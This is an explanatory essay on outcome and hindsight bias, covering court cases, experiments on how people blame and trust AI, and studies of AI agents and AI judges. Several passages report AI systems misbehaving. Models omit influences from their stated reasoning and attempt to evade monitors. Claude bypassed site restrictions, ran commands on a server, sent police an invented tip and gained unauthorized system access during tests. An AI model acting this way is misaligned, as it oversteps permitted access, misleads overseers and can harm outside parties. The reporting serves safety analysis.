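Courts must often judge a decision by what was knowable at the time. In a negligence case, as Kneer and Skoczeń explain, the question is what risk a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have seen. But the case reaches court only because somebody suffered harm, so the jury already knows the result. Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, cites an experiment in which most people who played town officials decided that a precaution against flooding was unnecessary. Most of those who played jurors after a flood thought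 that failing to take the same precaution had been negligent.

American courts give company directors more protection under the business judgment rule. They presume that directors acted on good information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Showing that a decision lost money is not enough to overcome that presumption. A good result doesn't always protect directors either. In the 1985 case *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, the directors of Trans Union had agreed to sell the company at a price well above what its shares had been trading for. Delaware's Supreme Court still found them grossly negligent, because they had approved the sale after a two-hour meeting without properly informing themselves of the company's value.

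Wittlin argues that courts sometimes go too far in excluding results. Wittlin again uses the likelihood ratio, under which a result is relevant if it is more probable under one side's account than under the other's. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), a police officer had shot a driver who reached into his coat. The officer described a quick movement, as if the driver were going for a weapon, but other witnesses disputed this. The driver was unarmed, but most of the appeals court's judges held that the jury should not hear this because the officer had not known it when he fired.

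The dissenting judges thought the fact that the driver was unarmed could help the jury decide what kind of movement he had made and whether to believe the officer. Wittlin's test supports their view. An unarmed man is presumably less likely than an armed one to move as if he were drawing a gun, so the lack of a weapon is some evidence against the officer's account. What the officer saw was Actor Information, and the jury had to rely partly on his word for it. If a video had shown the movement clearly, the lack of a weapon would have added little or nothing.

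Wittlin accepts that jurors may give results too much weight. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge can exclude relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. This rule offers little protection in a trial without a jury, because the judge has to see the evidence to decide whether to exclude it.

### Can an AI agent's log replace its results as evidence?

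An AI agent's log can contain both an automatic record of what the agent did, such as which database it searched and which order it placed, and the model's own explanation of its reasoning. The explanation deserves less trust because it can leave out what drove the choice.

Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates may not apply to newer ones.

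A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to do the task. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues found that models had difficulty hiding their aims from a monitor when the task was too hard to complete without writing out the steps. A model can choose a 90% on-time record over a 70% one without writing out any steps, so a tidy explanation of that choice may be weaker evidence than an explanation of a long calculation.

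How much weight the manager should still give the result depends on how far she can trust the log. Suppose she knows which supplier the agent ordered from, but not whether it first confirmed that the part was in stock. The risk of delay is 10% if the agent checked and 20% if it didn't. She starts out thinking that the two are equally likely. The agent says in its explanation that it checked, as would every agent that had. The table shows how her belief should change, depending on how often agents that skip the check also say they checked.

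| How often agents that skipped the check claim to have done it | Chance that the agent checked, given its claim | The same chance after a late delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 50% | 33% |
| Half the time | 67% | 50% |
| 5% of the time | 95% | 91% |
| Never | 100% | 100% |

If agents always claim to have checked, the explanation provides no evidence and she has only the delivery to go on. If they make the claim falsely half the time, one late delivery cancels out everything she learned from the explanation. If the supplier's stock system recorded whether the agent sent a query, she would not have to rely on the agent's account, and the late delivery would add no evidence about whether it had checked.

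## How do people judge AI systems after a good or bad result?

There is much less evidence about AI systems than about surgeons and gamblers, and the findings are mixed. Most experiments compare an AI system that made a mistake with one that did not. People who trust a system less after it gives wrong advice are reacting to how well it performed, which may be reasonable. Only one of the experiments described below tested for outcome bias by randomly assigning a good or bad result to the same AI decision, and it found signs of the opposite bias.

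### The same decision with a different result

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked 513 people in the United States to judge "Jarvis", who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version of the story, Jarvis is a human employee, a subcontractor company or a robot that makes its own decisions. The versions also differ in the weather and in whether Jarvis knows about the pollution. In a dry season the pollution makes many people ill, while in a rainy season it washes out and harms nobody. Each participant read one version and rated how much blame Jarvis deserved, from 1 to 7.

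When the employee or the company did not know about the pollution, people blamed them more after a dry season, which is the usual pattern. But they blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this an "inverse outcome effect".

The evidence for it is weak. The difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047, against the usual cutoff of 0.05), and not significant when it did not know (p = 0.078). Only about 43 people read each of the 12 versions, and groups that small can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. Toubia and colleagues had roughly 1,000 people for each version of the bypass story. The fertilizer story also does not give the chance of a dry season, so readers could have inferred the risk from the weather.

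Stuart and Kneer suggest that when a robot causes harm, people look for a human to hold responsible and so blame the robot less. When luck prevents the harm, on their account, people have less need to find such a person, so they blame the robot about as much as they would blame a human. If the effect is real, it could distort what AI systems learn from people's reactions. A robot that people blame less when it does more harm could learn to take more risks.

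*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) describes an experiment by Hong in which 248 people read about accidents involving a self-driving car or a human driver. The victim either survived or died. People consistently blamed the self-driving car more than the human, and they assigned more blame when the accident was more severe, which is closer to the usual pattern. Somebody got hurt in every version, so the study does not show how people would have judged the same driving if it had ended safely.

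### Trust after right and wrong advice

Suppose a diagnostic system wrongly tells two patients that they are at low risk of colon cancer. One insists on a colonoscopy anyway, which saves his life. The other goes home and later learns that he has cancer. The system made the same mistake with both, but the second patient may well trust it less. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) uses this example to introduce an experiment on how trust changes from moment to moment.

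The researchers showed 75 people a series of pictures and then tested their memory in 40 trials. In each trial, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, saw an automated aid's suggestion, and gave a final answer. They then learned whether that answer was right and rated their trust in the aid on a scale converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

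| First answer | Aid's suggestion | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

When people had the right answer and the aid suggested the wrong one, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to it and by 3.7 if they did not (d = 0.36). Yang and colleagues interpret this as outcome bias, because the suggestion was equally wrong in both cases. However, people chose whether to follow the aid, so the results were not randomly assigned, and people may have been less sure of their memory when they followed it. After a correct suggestion, the final result made no significant difference to trust.

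In the experiment, wrong suggestions lowered trust about three times as much as right ones raised it. A stronger reaction to the rarer event is not necessarily a bias. If someone thinks the aid is equally likely to be 70%, 80% or 90% accurate, one wrong suggestion should lower the accuracy she expects from 80% to 76.7%, while one right suggestion should raise it only to 80.8%. The fall is four times the size of the rise. Average trust after the last trial was also higher for the more accurate aids, at 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid.

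People also seem to have judged the aid against their own answers. A correct suggestion raised trust by 1.9 points when it led them to fix a mistake, but by only 1.2 when they had already chosen the right picture. The aid was correct in both cases, but it was more useful to someone who would otherwise have been wrong.

### Do people abandon algorithms that make mistakes?

People can lose confidence in an algorithm even when it does better than the alternative. In five experiments described in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people tie their pay to forecasts from either a statistical model or a human. Participants who had first watched the model make imperfect forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not watched it, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

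The people who watched the model learned something real about its accuracy, so this is not a test of outcome bias. But their mistake resembles switching from supplier A to supplier B after a few late deliveries, because the model's misses are a reason to reject it only if another forecaster would have missed less often.

One AI system's failure can also damage the reputation of others. Manoli and colleagues ran two experiments, with 720 and 684 people, about an office assistant, either an AI or a human, who followed normal procedure or deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. People thought worse of AIs in general when the AI misbehaved, but the human's misbehavior did not significantly change their view of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues also cite 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 people, in which an AI's wrong decisions about welfare programs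 affected opinions of other AIs more than a human's mistakes affected opinions of other humans.

These experiments varied how the assistant behaved or whether it made an error, so participants had good reason to think worse of the assistant itself. The findings still suggest that outcome bias could be harmful. A manager who wrongly blames one purchasing agent for a late delivery might lose trust in the company's other AI agents too.

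### Is an algorithm fairer when it rules in your favor?

People rate an algorithm as fairer when it gives them what they want. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested this on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They told the workers that the site was trying out an algorithm to decide who would earn a "Masters" qualification, which often leads to better-paid tasks. The workers read how the algorithm worked and how often it made mistakes about different demographic groups. The researchers then gave each worker a pass or a fail at random.

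People who passed rated the algorithm as fairer than people who did not. Passing affected ratings more than learning that the algorithm had similar error rates across groups, though it had less effect on people with more education.

The ratings may be partly reasonable. A worker who is sure she deserves the qualification can treat a fail as evidence that the algorithm makes mistakes, although one mistake adds little to the error rates she has already read. The study also differs from a test of outcome bias because the pass or fail was the algorithm's decision, whereas Baron and Hershey varied what happened after a decision. A company that surveys its users about fairness still faces a similar problem, because an algorithm that approves more people may get better ratings without being any fairer.

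### Who gets the blame when AI is involved?

Most research on blame starts with a harm that has already happened. It can show how people divide the blame, but not how much less they would have assigned if the same decision had turned out well.

Studies of automated vehicles have mixed results on whether people blame the machine more than the human. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite one in which an automated driver got less blame than the human sharing the driving when both made errors. In another, automated drivers got more blame than human drivers across the situations tested.

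When a physician who used AI harms a patient, how people judge the physician seems to depend on what the AI recommended. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose decision had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the physician had accepted or rejected the advice. If the AI had recommended standard care, people were less inclined to hold the physician liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. If it had recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect the physician.

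People may also shift blame from an AI system to somebody else. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm, such as a scam that used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. At first the jurors could assign fault to the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, or the AI system itself, and 36% assigned some to the AI. They then learned that an AI system cannot be legally at fault and had to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in between 27% and 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

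This can cost a victim a lot of money. Suppose a victim has lost $100,000 and a juror moves 10 percentage points of fault from the AI to her. Under the rule of comparative negligence, she would lose $10,000 of her compensation. Under the stricter rule of contributory negligence, a victim with any share of the fault gets nothing.

People who work alongside AI may also take on extra blame. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, each with 296 to 602 people, about a two-member team that processes bank loans. The team makes a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and participants aren't told which member caused it. On a 100-point scale, they held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was a second human, even when they had to imagine being that human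 themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as having less freedom to act on its own, and so expect its human partner to have been in control.

One of these experiments also varied how harmful the mistake was. People gave the AI's human partner a responsibility score of 65.6 for a serious lending violation and 65.0 for a filing error. The two stories described different mistakes, so the similar scores don't show that the severity of the result hardly mattered, and this was not a test of outcome bias either.

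*Hiding Behind Machines*, a 2021 study, found a different pattern when people hand a task over completely. When the task went well, others judged them the same whether they had used a machine or another person. When it caused harm, those who had used a machine avoided punishment more easily. Perhaps people expect a team member to keep an eye on the AI but see someone who delegates as further from the decision. No experiment described here tests that explanation directly.

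### Near misses

A near miss is a case where something could have gone badly wrong but, by luck, did not. People who judge decisions by their results will tend to overlook near misses, even though these can reveal a serious flaw before it does damage.

In one experiment in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked participants, including NASA staff and students, to judge a manager who had cut corners before launching an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission succeeded without trouble. In another, a design flaw the manager had failed to investigate caused a problem, but the craft survived because of a lucky alignment with the sun. In the third, the same flaw destroyed the mission. Participants judged the manager about as favorably after the near miss as after the trouble-free success, and more harshly after the failure.

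Readers of the near-miss version had learned that the flaw was real, which gave them a good reason to rate the manager lower than readers of the success version did. They seem to have paid more attention to the mission's survival.

Dillon and Tinsley also found that near misses can encourage people to take risks. Participants had to decide whether a Mars rover should keep driving when a dust storm might damage it. Everyone received the same odds, but those who had learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. A company could likewise become more willing to let an AI agent skip a safety check after the agent has repeatedly done so without causing trouble.

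Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recently had several apparent near misses. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to avoid limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact", but it still cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

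The form is the clearest example of a bad decision with a harmless result. According to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), Claude sent the police an invented tip. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October 2026 that the tip went to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where it was treated as spam. If detectives had believed it, they might have wasted time or suspected an innocent person. Claude's decision would have been no worse in that case, because Claude had no control over how the police would respond.

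Some of the other actions may have been harmless because they carried little risk. Using a URL shortener seems unlikely to hurt anyone, whereas running commands on somebody else's server could do serious damage. We can't tell from the minimal impact whether the risk was low or the outcome was lucky. Even if one in 20 such actions caused serious harm, ten in a row would be harmless about 60% of the time.

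When Anthropic cut web access, it responded to the risk as well as the result, which Dillon and Tinsley's participants largely failed to do. But Anthropic might have reacted less strongly to the October cases if it had not seen more serious incidents shortly before. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published a month earlier, describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

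Near misses can also easily go unnoticed because people rarely complain about harmless results. A company may have to search its records for risky behavior instead of waiting for reports of damage. After the security incidents, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four cases, but it overlooked some transcripts from tests that had internet access. After finding the fourth case, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. They found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

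## Do AI systems show outcome bias when they judge decisions?

Some AI models abandon a good choice after a chance failure, but mostly when they are given a written lesson about that failure. There is less evidence on AI systems that grade other decisions, and it is mixed.

According to *BabelJudge* (2026), developers increasingly use language models to evaluate trajectories, the full records of agents' steps in a run. A judge with outcome bias would give the purchasing agent a lower score because supplier A delivered late. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a related fault, in which judges check only whether the final result is correct and so miss errors in the reasoning. Some agents also judge their own work when they write lessons for later runs, so one mistaken verdict can harm those runs too.

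### Bad luck in an agent's notes

*Lessons from Luck*, an experiment that Kazuki Nakayashiki ran in October 2026, tests whether such lessons let chance affect later decisions. It uses 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices. An agent can do each task with either of two tools that cost the same. In a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, the better tool succeeded 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%.

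In a scripted previous run, an agent used one of the tools, and Nakayashiki assigned the result, either a success or a temporary error. Each task therefore had four versions, pairing a good or bad decision with good or bad luck. A model read the script and wrote a lesson from it, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the previous result and the lesson, and named the tool it would use first in the next run.

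The second session had all the evidence about the tools that the lesson's writer had. Nakayashiki also kept only tasks in which the better tool would stay clearly ahead after one more failure. Eleven models gave about 90,000 answers. The table shows how often they chose the worse tool after a run with the better one.

| Result of the better tool's last run | Note in the model's memory | Chose the worse tool next |
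|---|---|---|
| Failure | Lesson written from that failure | 11.6% |
| Failure | Lesson written as if the run had succeeded | 0.4% |
| Failure | Irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| Success | Lesson written as if the run had failed | 0.2% |
| Success | Lesson written from that success | 0.1% |
| Success | Irrelevant fact | 0.1% |

The failure alone had little effect, as models that knew about it but had only an irrelevant note stayed with the better tool more than 99% of the time. The lesson also did no harm after a success. To isolate the effect of combining the failure with the lesson, Nakayashiki subtracted the failure's effect without a lesson from its effect with one: (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points. No model received a note that repeated the failure without giving advice, so some of the effect could come from reading about the failure twice.

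Suppose the better tool works 86% of the time and the worse one 60%. A model that always uses the better tool will fail in 14% of runs. If a model instead switches to the worse tool after 11.6% of chance failures, it will fail in about 17% of the runs that come right after a chance failure.

The experiment measured choices rather than ratings, so some of the switching may not reflect a low opinion of the original decision. For example, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a lesson to try the other backup tool immediately if the first one fails. This is sensible advice within a single run, but in the next session the model cited it as a reason to start a new run with the worse tool.

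A lesson by Grok 4.7 comes closer to outcome bias. After one chance failure, Grok called the historical success rate "a weak tie-break, not a health check", rejecting the reasoning behind a sound decision. In another task, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote instead that the choice had been sound and that a tool with this record should fail about once in eight runs. Nakayashiki did not measure how common each kind of lesson was.

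### Could the failure have been a warning?

A model may switch tools because the failure could be a sign that the better tool has just broken. In half of the tasks, the log ruled this out with a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. The combined effect of the lesson and the failure was 4.2 percentage points in those tasks, compared with 18.1 points in the other half, where the log contained no information about this. The two halves contained different tasks, so the comparison is not a strict test of the statement's effect.

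With success rates of 86% and 60%, switching is reasonable only if the model estimates more than about a 30% chance that the better tool is now useless, because 70% of 86% is roughly 60%. That would be a lot of suspicion to base on one temporary error, especially as the instructions described both tools as operational and the log as stable for months. However, the model was told only that its notes came from earlier runs, so it might have treated a lesson as reflecting more experience than the log contained. The 4.2-point effect is therefore clearer evidence of a mistake than the switching is.

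### Differences between models

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance, whichever lesson they had. The next table covers the other eight models. Its last two columns show the results after Nakayashiki changed the instructions for writing the lesson.

| Model | Standard lesson | Irrelevant note | Lesson with a decision-quality reminder | Lesson from one shared instruction |
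|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.0% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| **Average of all 11 models** | **11.6%** | **0.4%** | **7.5%** | **3.1%** |

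Each model read only its own lessons, so these figures can't show whether a model wrote worse lessons or was more easily misled by them. Two results hint that how a model reads its lessons matters. Claude Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67% of its lessons from chance failures but never chose it afterward. Grok 4.7 never named the worse tool in its own lessons from such failures, yet switched to it in about a tenth of runs.

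Models that resisted a bad instruction could still be misled by a misleading lesson. In another condition, the note ordered the model to use the worse tool every time. Kimi K3 ignored this order in all 1,024 cases and Grok 4.7 in all but four. A company that tested either model only with planted orders would have missed the effect of misleading lessons.

### Lucky successes

The lessons almost never led models to repeat a bad choice that had worked out. When the worse tool had succeeded by luck, models given the resulting lesson chose that tool again in 0.4% of runs, compared with 0.3% for models given an irrelevant note. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most affected, choosing it again in 8 of 256 runs, compared with none after an irrelevant note.

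This is more encouraging than Otto's warning about dumb luck would suggest, but the models had a log that showed which tool was worse. An agent without one might be easier to fool. The scripts also differed in that the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one.

Nakayashiki suggests that the memory system's instructions may also explain why failures had more effect. ReasoningBank uses separate instructions for successes and failures. The instructions for failures tell the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent such a failure, which implies that something needs to change.

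### Better instructions for writing lessons

Nakayashiki first tried giving the model a three-sentence reminder to judge the decision only on what was known beforehand, not to treat a single result as proof either way, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. The reminder lowered the average rate of worse choices after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%.

The second change used the same instruction after successes and failures and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. The rate fell to 3.1%, but because these two edits were made together, it's unclear which of them helped. Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4.

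Every failure in the experiment was bad luck, so there was nothing to learn from the failures. An instruction that makes it easier to conclude that nothing needs to change might also lead an agent to keep using a broken tool. Anyone adopting these instructions should test them on failures caused by bad luck and on failures caused by real faults.

### Are models wiser after the event?

Older models seem to have had a stronger hindsight bias than people. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight published experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. *Lessons from Luck* reports that one of these experiments, on hindsight in judgments of legal responsibility, found much larger effects in the models than in people.

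Effect sizes for AI models need some caution. Almeida and colleagues found that the models tended to show larger effects than people did, partly because the models' answers varied less. Less variation raises Cohen's d, so a model that gives almost the same answer every time can have a huge d even when the gap between its averages is ordinary.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), a preregistered study, did not find the usual hindsight bias in newer models. Jhang gave models 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes, and asked how likely each outcome was. In separate sessions, Jhang told the model which outcome had happened, then asked it to set this aside and predict from the situation alone. Hindsight bias would raise the model's estimate for the revealed outcome, as it raised people's estimates in Fischhoff's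 study.

The estimates fell slightly in all four setups in which Jhang formally tested for a rise: one with GPT-6.1 Sol, one with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and two with Gemini 3.8 Flash, at low and high effort. The instruction to ignore the outcome may have made the models overcorrect somewhat. When Jhang left it out, the estimates were 3.9 points higher for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.9 points higher for Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort.

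However, Jhang cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues in which models' judgments shifted in line with hindsight bias when the models had complete clinical timelines. Whether a model shows the bias may therefore depend on the task and the wording of the question.

Models can also overreact to the latest result when they make their own choices. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people choose between two options 100 times. After each choice, the player learned how many points each option would have given. In one game, option B gave 9 points half the time, and option A gave 6 points whenever B gave nothing, so B was better on average, at 4.5 points against 3.

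When the models played this game as an ordinary chat, they almost always chose whichever option had just won, while people did so only 58% of the time. A player who always does this will choose B about half the time and average 3.75 points, whereas always choosing B averages 4.5.

This is not quite outcome bias, because the players had to learn the payoffs from the results. But one more result should have made little difference after dozens of rounds. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently. In Nakayashiki's experiment, most models ignored a single failure when they had a long record to consult and no lesson about it.

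### Has the model seen the test before?

A model may do well on a famous psychology problem because the answer was in its training data. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) found an example in Jev, a model that returns quick structured decisions instead of text. They asked it whether a person was more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Having the job must be at least as likely, since everyone in the second category is also in the first. Jev answered the classic version correctly all 500 times but got an adapted version wrong all 500 times.

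The same could happen with outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's bypass story was published in 1988 and usually appears with an explanation of the mistake it illustrates. A model could recognize the story and give the textbook answer, yet still rate a purchasing agent's decision lower because a delivery came late. It could also reproduce the human pattern because it has read about it.

Almeida and colleagues used published stories, so their results are the most likely to reflect memorized training data. Jhang's situations come from a public test set that the models may have seen in training. Horowitz and Plonsky used a standard kind of game, but the payoffs were random, so no model could have memorized which option would win next. Nakayashiki's tasks had invented tool names and were new when the models were tested on them.

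Two large test batteries also used new scenarios. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) generated 30,000 tests about managers' decisions and ran them on 20 models. It covered 30 biases, including hindsight bias, and found each in at least some models. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models, but the eight biases it studied included neither outcome bias nor hindsight bias.

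None of these studies gives models the basic test that Baron and Hershey gave people, in which the odds are known, the result is randomly assigned and the subject rates the decision. This test would be easy to run on new stories. Nothing carries over to a fresh session, so the same model could rate the same order when it arrives late, when it arrives on time and when no result is given.

### Which remedies work on AI judges?

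Apart from Nakayashiki's new instructions, researchers tested the remedies below on related biases rather than on outcome bias itself.

Telling an AI judge to ignore something does not reliably work. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines what happens when a judge sees an earlier score for the same work. It tested remedies on only one combination of model and task, and neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the earlier score's influence.

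Giving the judge better evidence may not be enough either. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an AI judge inspected a database and confirmed that an agent had correctly moved all 200 rows. But after reading a false verdict from a supposed expert, it still failed the agent, with a score of 0.70 instead of 0.99. A bad result might similarly influence a judge, even one that can check every step.

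Hiding information from a model works better than asking the model to ignore it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Both models' answers changed with the applicant's race and gender. Asking GPT-4.1 to answer as if it did not know these details more than doubled the gap between its answers and those it gave when it really did not know them.

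The researchers then showed each model the answer of a fresh copy of itself that had never seen the details. This brought the model's decisions much closer to its blind ones and reduced sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. But the models seldom consulted a copy on their own. GPT-4.1 did so only 24% of the time when it had the option and was instructed to ignore race and gender. A company that wants a blind verdict should therefore remove the result before the model sees the case, as it would have to for human reviewers.

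For the purchasing agent, this would mean sending a fresh judge the suppliers' records and the agent's choice, but not the delivery date, so that a delay could not sway the judge. The outcomes of famous decisions are harder to hide because a model may already know them from training. *HindsightBench* (2026) examines this problem in models asked to make trading decisions as if it were September 2008, even though they may know what the markets did next. Models are unlikely to know the outcomes of a company's own recent orders from training.

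Another approach is to record a judgment before any feedback arrives. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) takes this idea from a book by the former poker player Annie Duke. Before reading a user's reply, the agent writes down its main claims, the checks that support them and how confident it is in each. It can then refer to this record when it decides whether to change its work.

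Bui cites outcome bias as a motivation for having a model write a record before it reads a complaint, but tested the method on mistaken criticism. In one set of code reviews, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite abandoned correct work in 28.4% of cases without the record and in none with it. For the stronger Gemini 4.0 Argon, the rate fell from 8.9% to zero. Writing the same record after reading the complaint gave very little of the benefit. In a small test on professional reports, however, Gemini 4.0 Argon's rate rose from zero to 6.7% with the record.

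These results fit the flood experiments, where a figure helped most when people could see it as they judged. An AI judge could likewise record its view of the purchasing agent's choice, including the 90% and 70% figures, and consult that record once the delivery date is known. However, a complaint is someone's opinion of the work, and Bui's agents could often check it by running a test, while no test can show a judge that a particular delay was bad luck.

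## What does a result show when the alternatives were never tried?

A result alone, such as the late order from supplier A, does not show whether the choice made any difference, because nobody can observe what the rejected option would have produced. More data can show which option does better on average, but it may still be unclear whether the choice made a difference in most individual cases.

Statisticians describe the problem using potential outcomes, the results that each available option would have produced in one case. Suppose an AI system chooses between two options in a case that will end in success (1) or failure (0). Y(1) is the result under the option it chose, and Y(0) is the result under the alternative. The effect of the choice is Y(1) − Y(0). It is 1 if the case succeeded but would have failed under the alternative, −1 if it failed but would have succeeded under the alternative,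 and 0 if the result would have been the same either way.

Only one of the two results ever becomes known. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Building on a model by the statistician Donald Rubin, Holland describes two ways around it, both of which need assumptions. Someone who flicks a light switch can reasonably assume that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment earlier and nothing else has changed. But a fourth grader who has spent a year on a new arithmetic program can't go back and spend the same year on the old one. Researchers can instead give the two programs to different groups of children and compare the average scores, which shows the new program's average effect but not its effect on any one child.

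### What a perfect experiment leaves open

Suppose a company assigns thousands of cases at random, half to the AI's option and half to the alternative. The AI's option succeeds in 70% of cases and the alternative in 50%, so the average gain is 20 percentage points. The company still doesn't know how many of the cases that succeeded with the AI's option would have failed with the alternative.

Let *b* be the share of cases that would succeed under both options. The AI's option succeeds in 70% of cases, so the share it rescues, meaning cases that would fail under the alternative, is 70% − *b*. The alternative succeeds in 50% of cases, so the share the AI's option spoils, meaning cases that would succeed only under the alternative, is 50% − *b*. The remaining share, *b* − 20%, fails under both options.

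No share can be negative, so *b* must be between 20% and 50%. The rescued share can then be anything from 20% to 50%, and the spoiled share anything from 0% to 30%. The table shows the two extremes, and its middle column shows the case where success under one option is unrelated to success under the other. The experiment would produce the same 70% and 50% in all three cases.

| | Least overlap in successes | Unrelated successes | Most overlap in successes |
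|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed under both options | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Rescued by the AI's option | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| Spoiled by the AI's option | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| Fail under both options | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| **After a success: chance that the alternative would have failed** | 71% | 50% | 29% |
| **After a failure: chance that the alternative would have succeeded** | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The figures for a single success are the lowest and highest possible rescued shares, 20% and 50%, divided by the 70% of cases in which the AI's option succeeds, which gives 29% and 71%. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; first published in 2000) derives these limits and shows that nobody can narrow them without further assumptions. A failure is even less informative, because the alternative might have succeeded in all or none of the 30% of cases in which the AI's option fails.

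By the same arithmetic, when a part from supplier A arrives late, the chance that B would have been on time could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. When a part from A arrives on time, the chance that B would have been late is between 22% and 33%.

These ranges are reliable only if the case is like those in the experiment. If the AI picks the option itself, it may do so mainly in easy cases, where the alternative would have worked too, or mainly in cases where nothing else could work. Tian and Pearl show that in that situation the experiment alone puts no limits on the chance that the alternative would have failed.

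Knowing more about how the options work can narrow the range. If the AI's option is the alternative plus a harmless safety check, it never spoils a case. The rescued share must then be exactly 20%, and the chance that a given success was a rescue is 29%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even partial knowledge of what causes what can tighten the limits.

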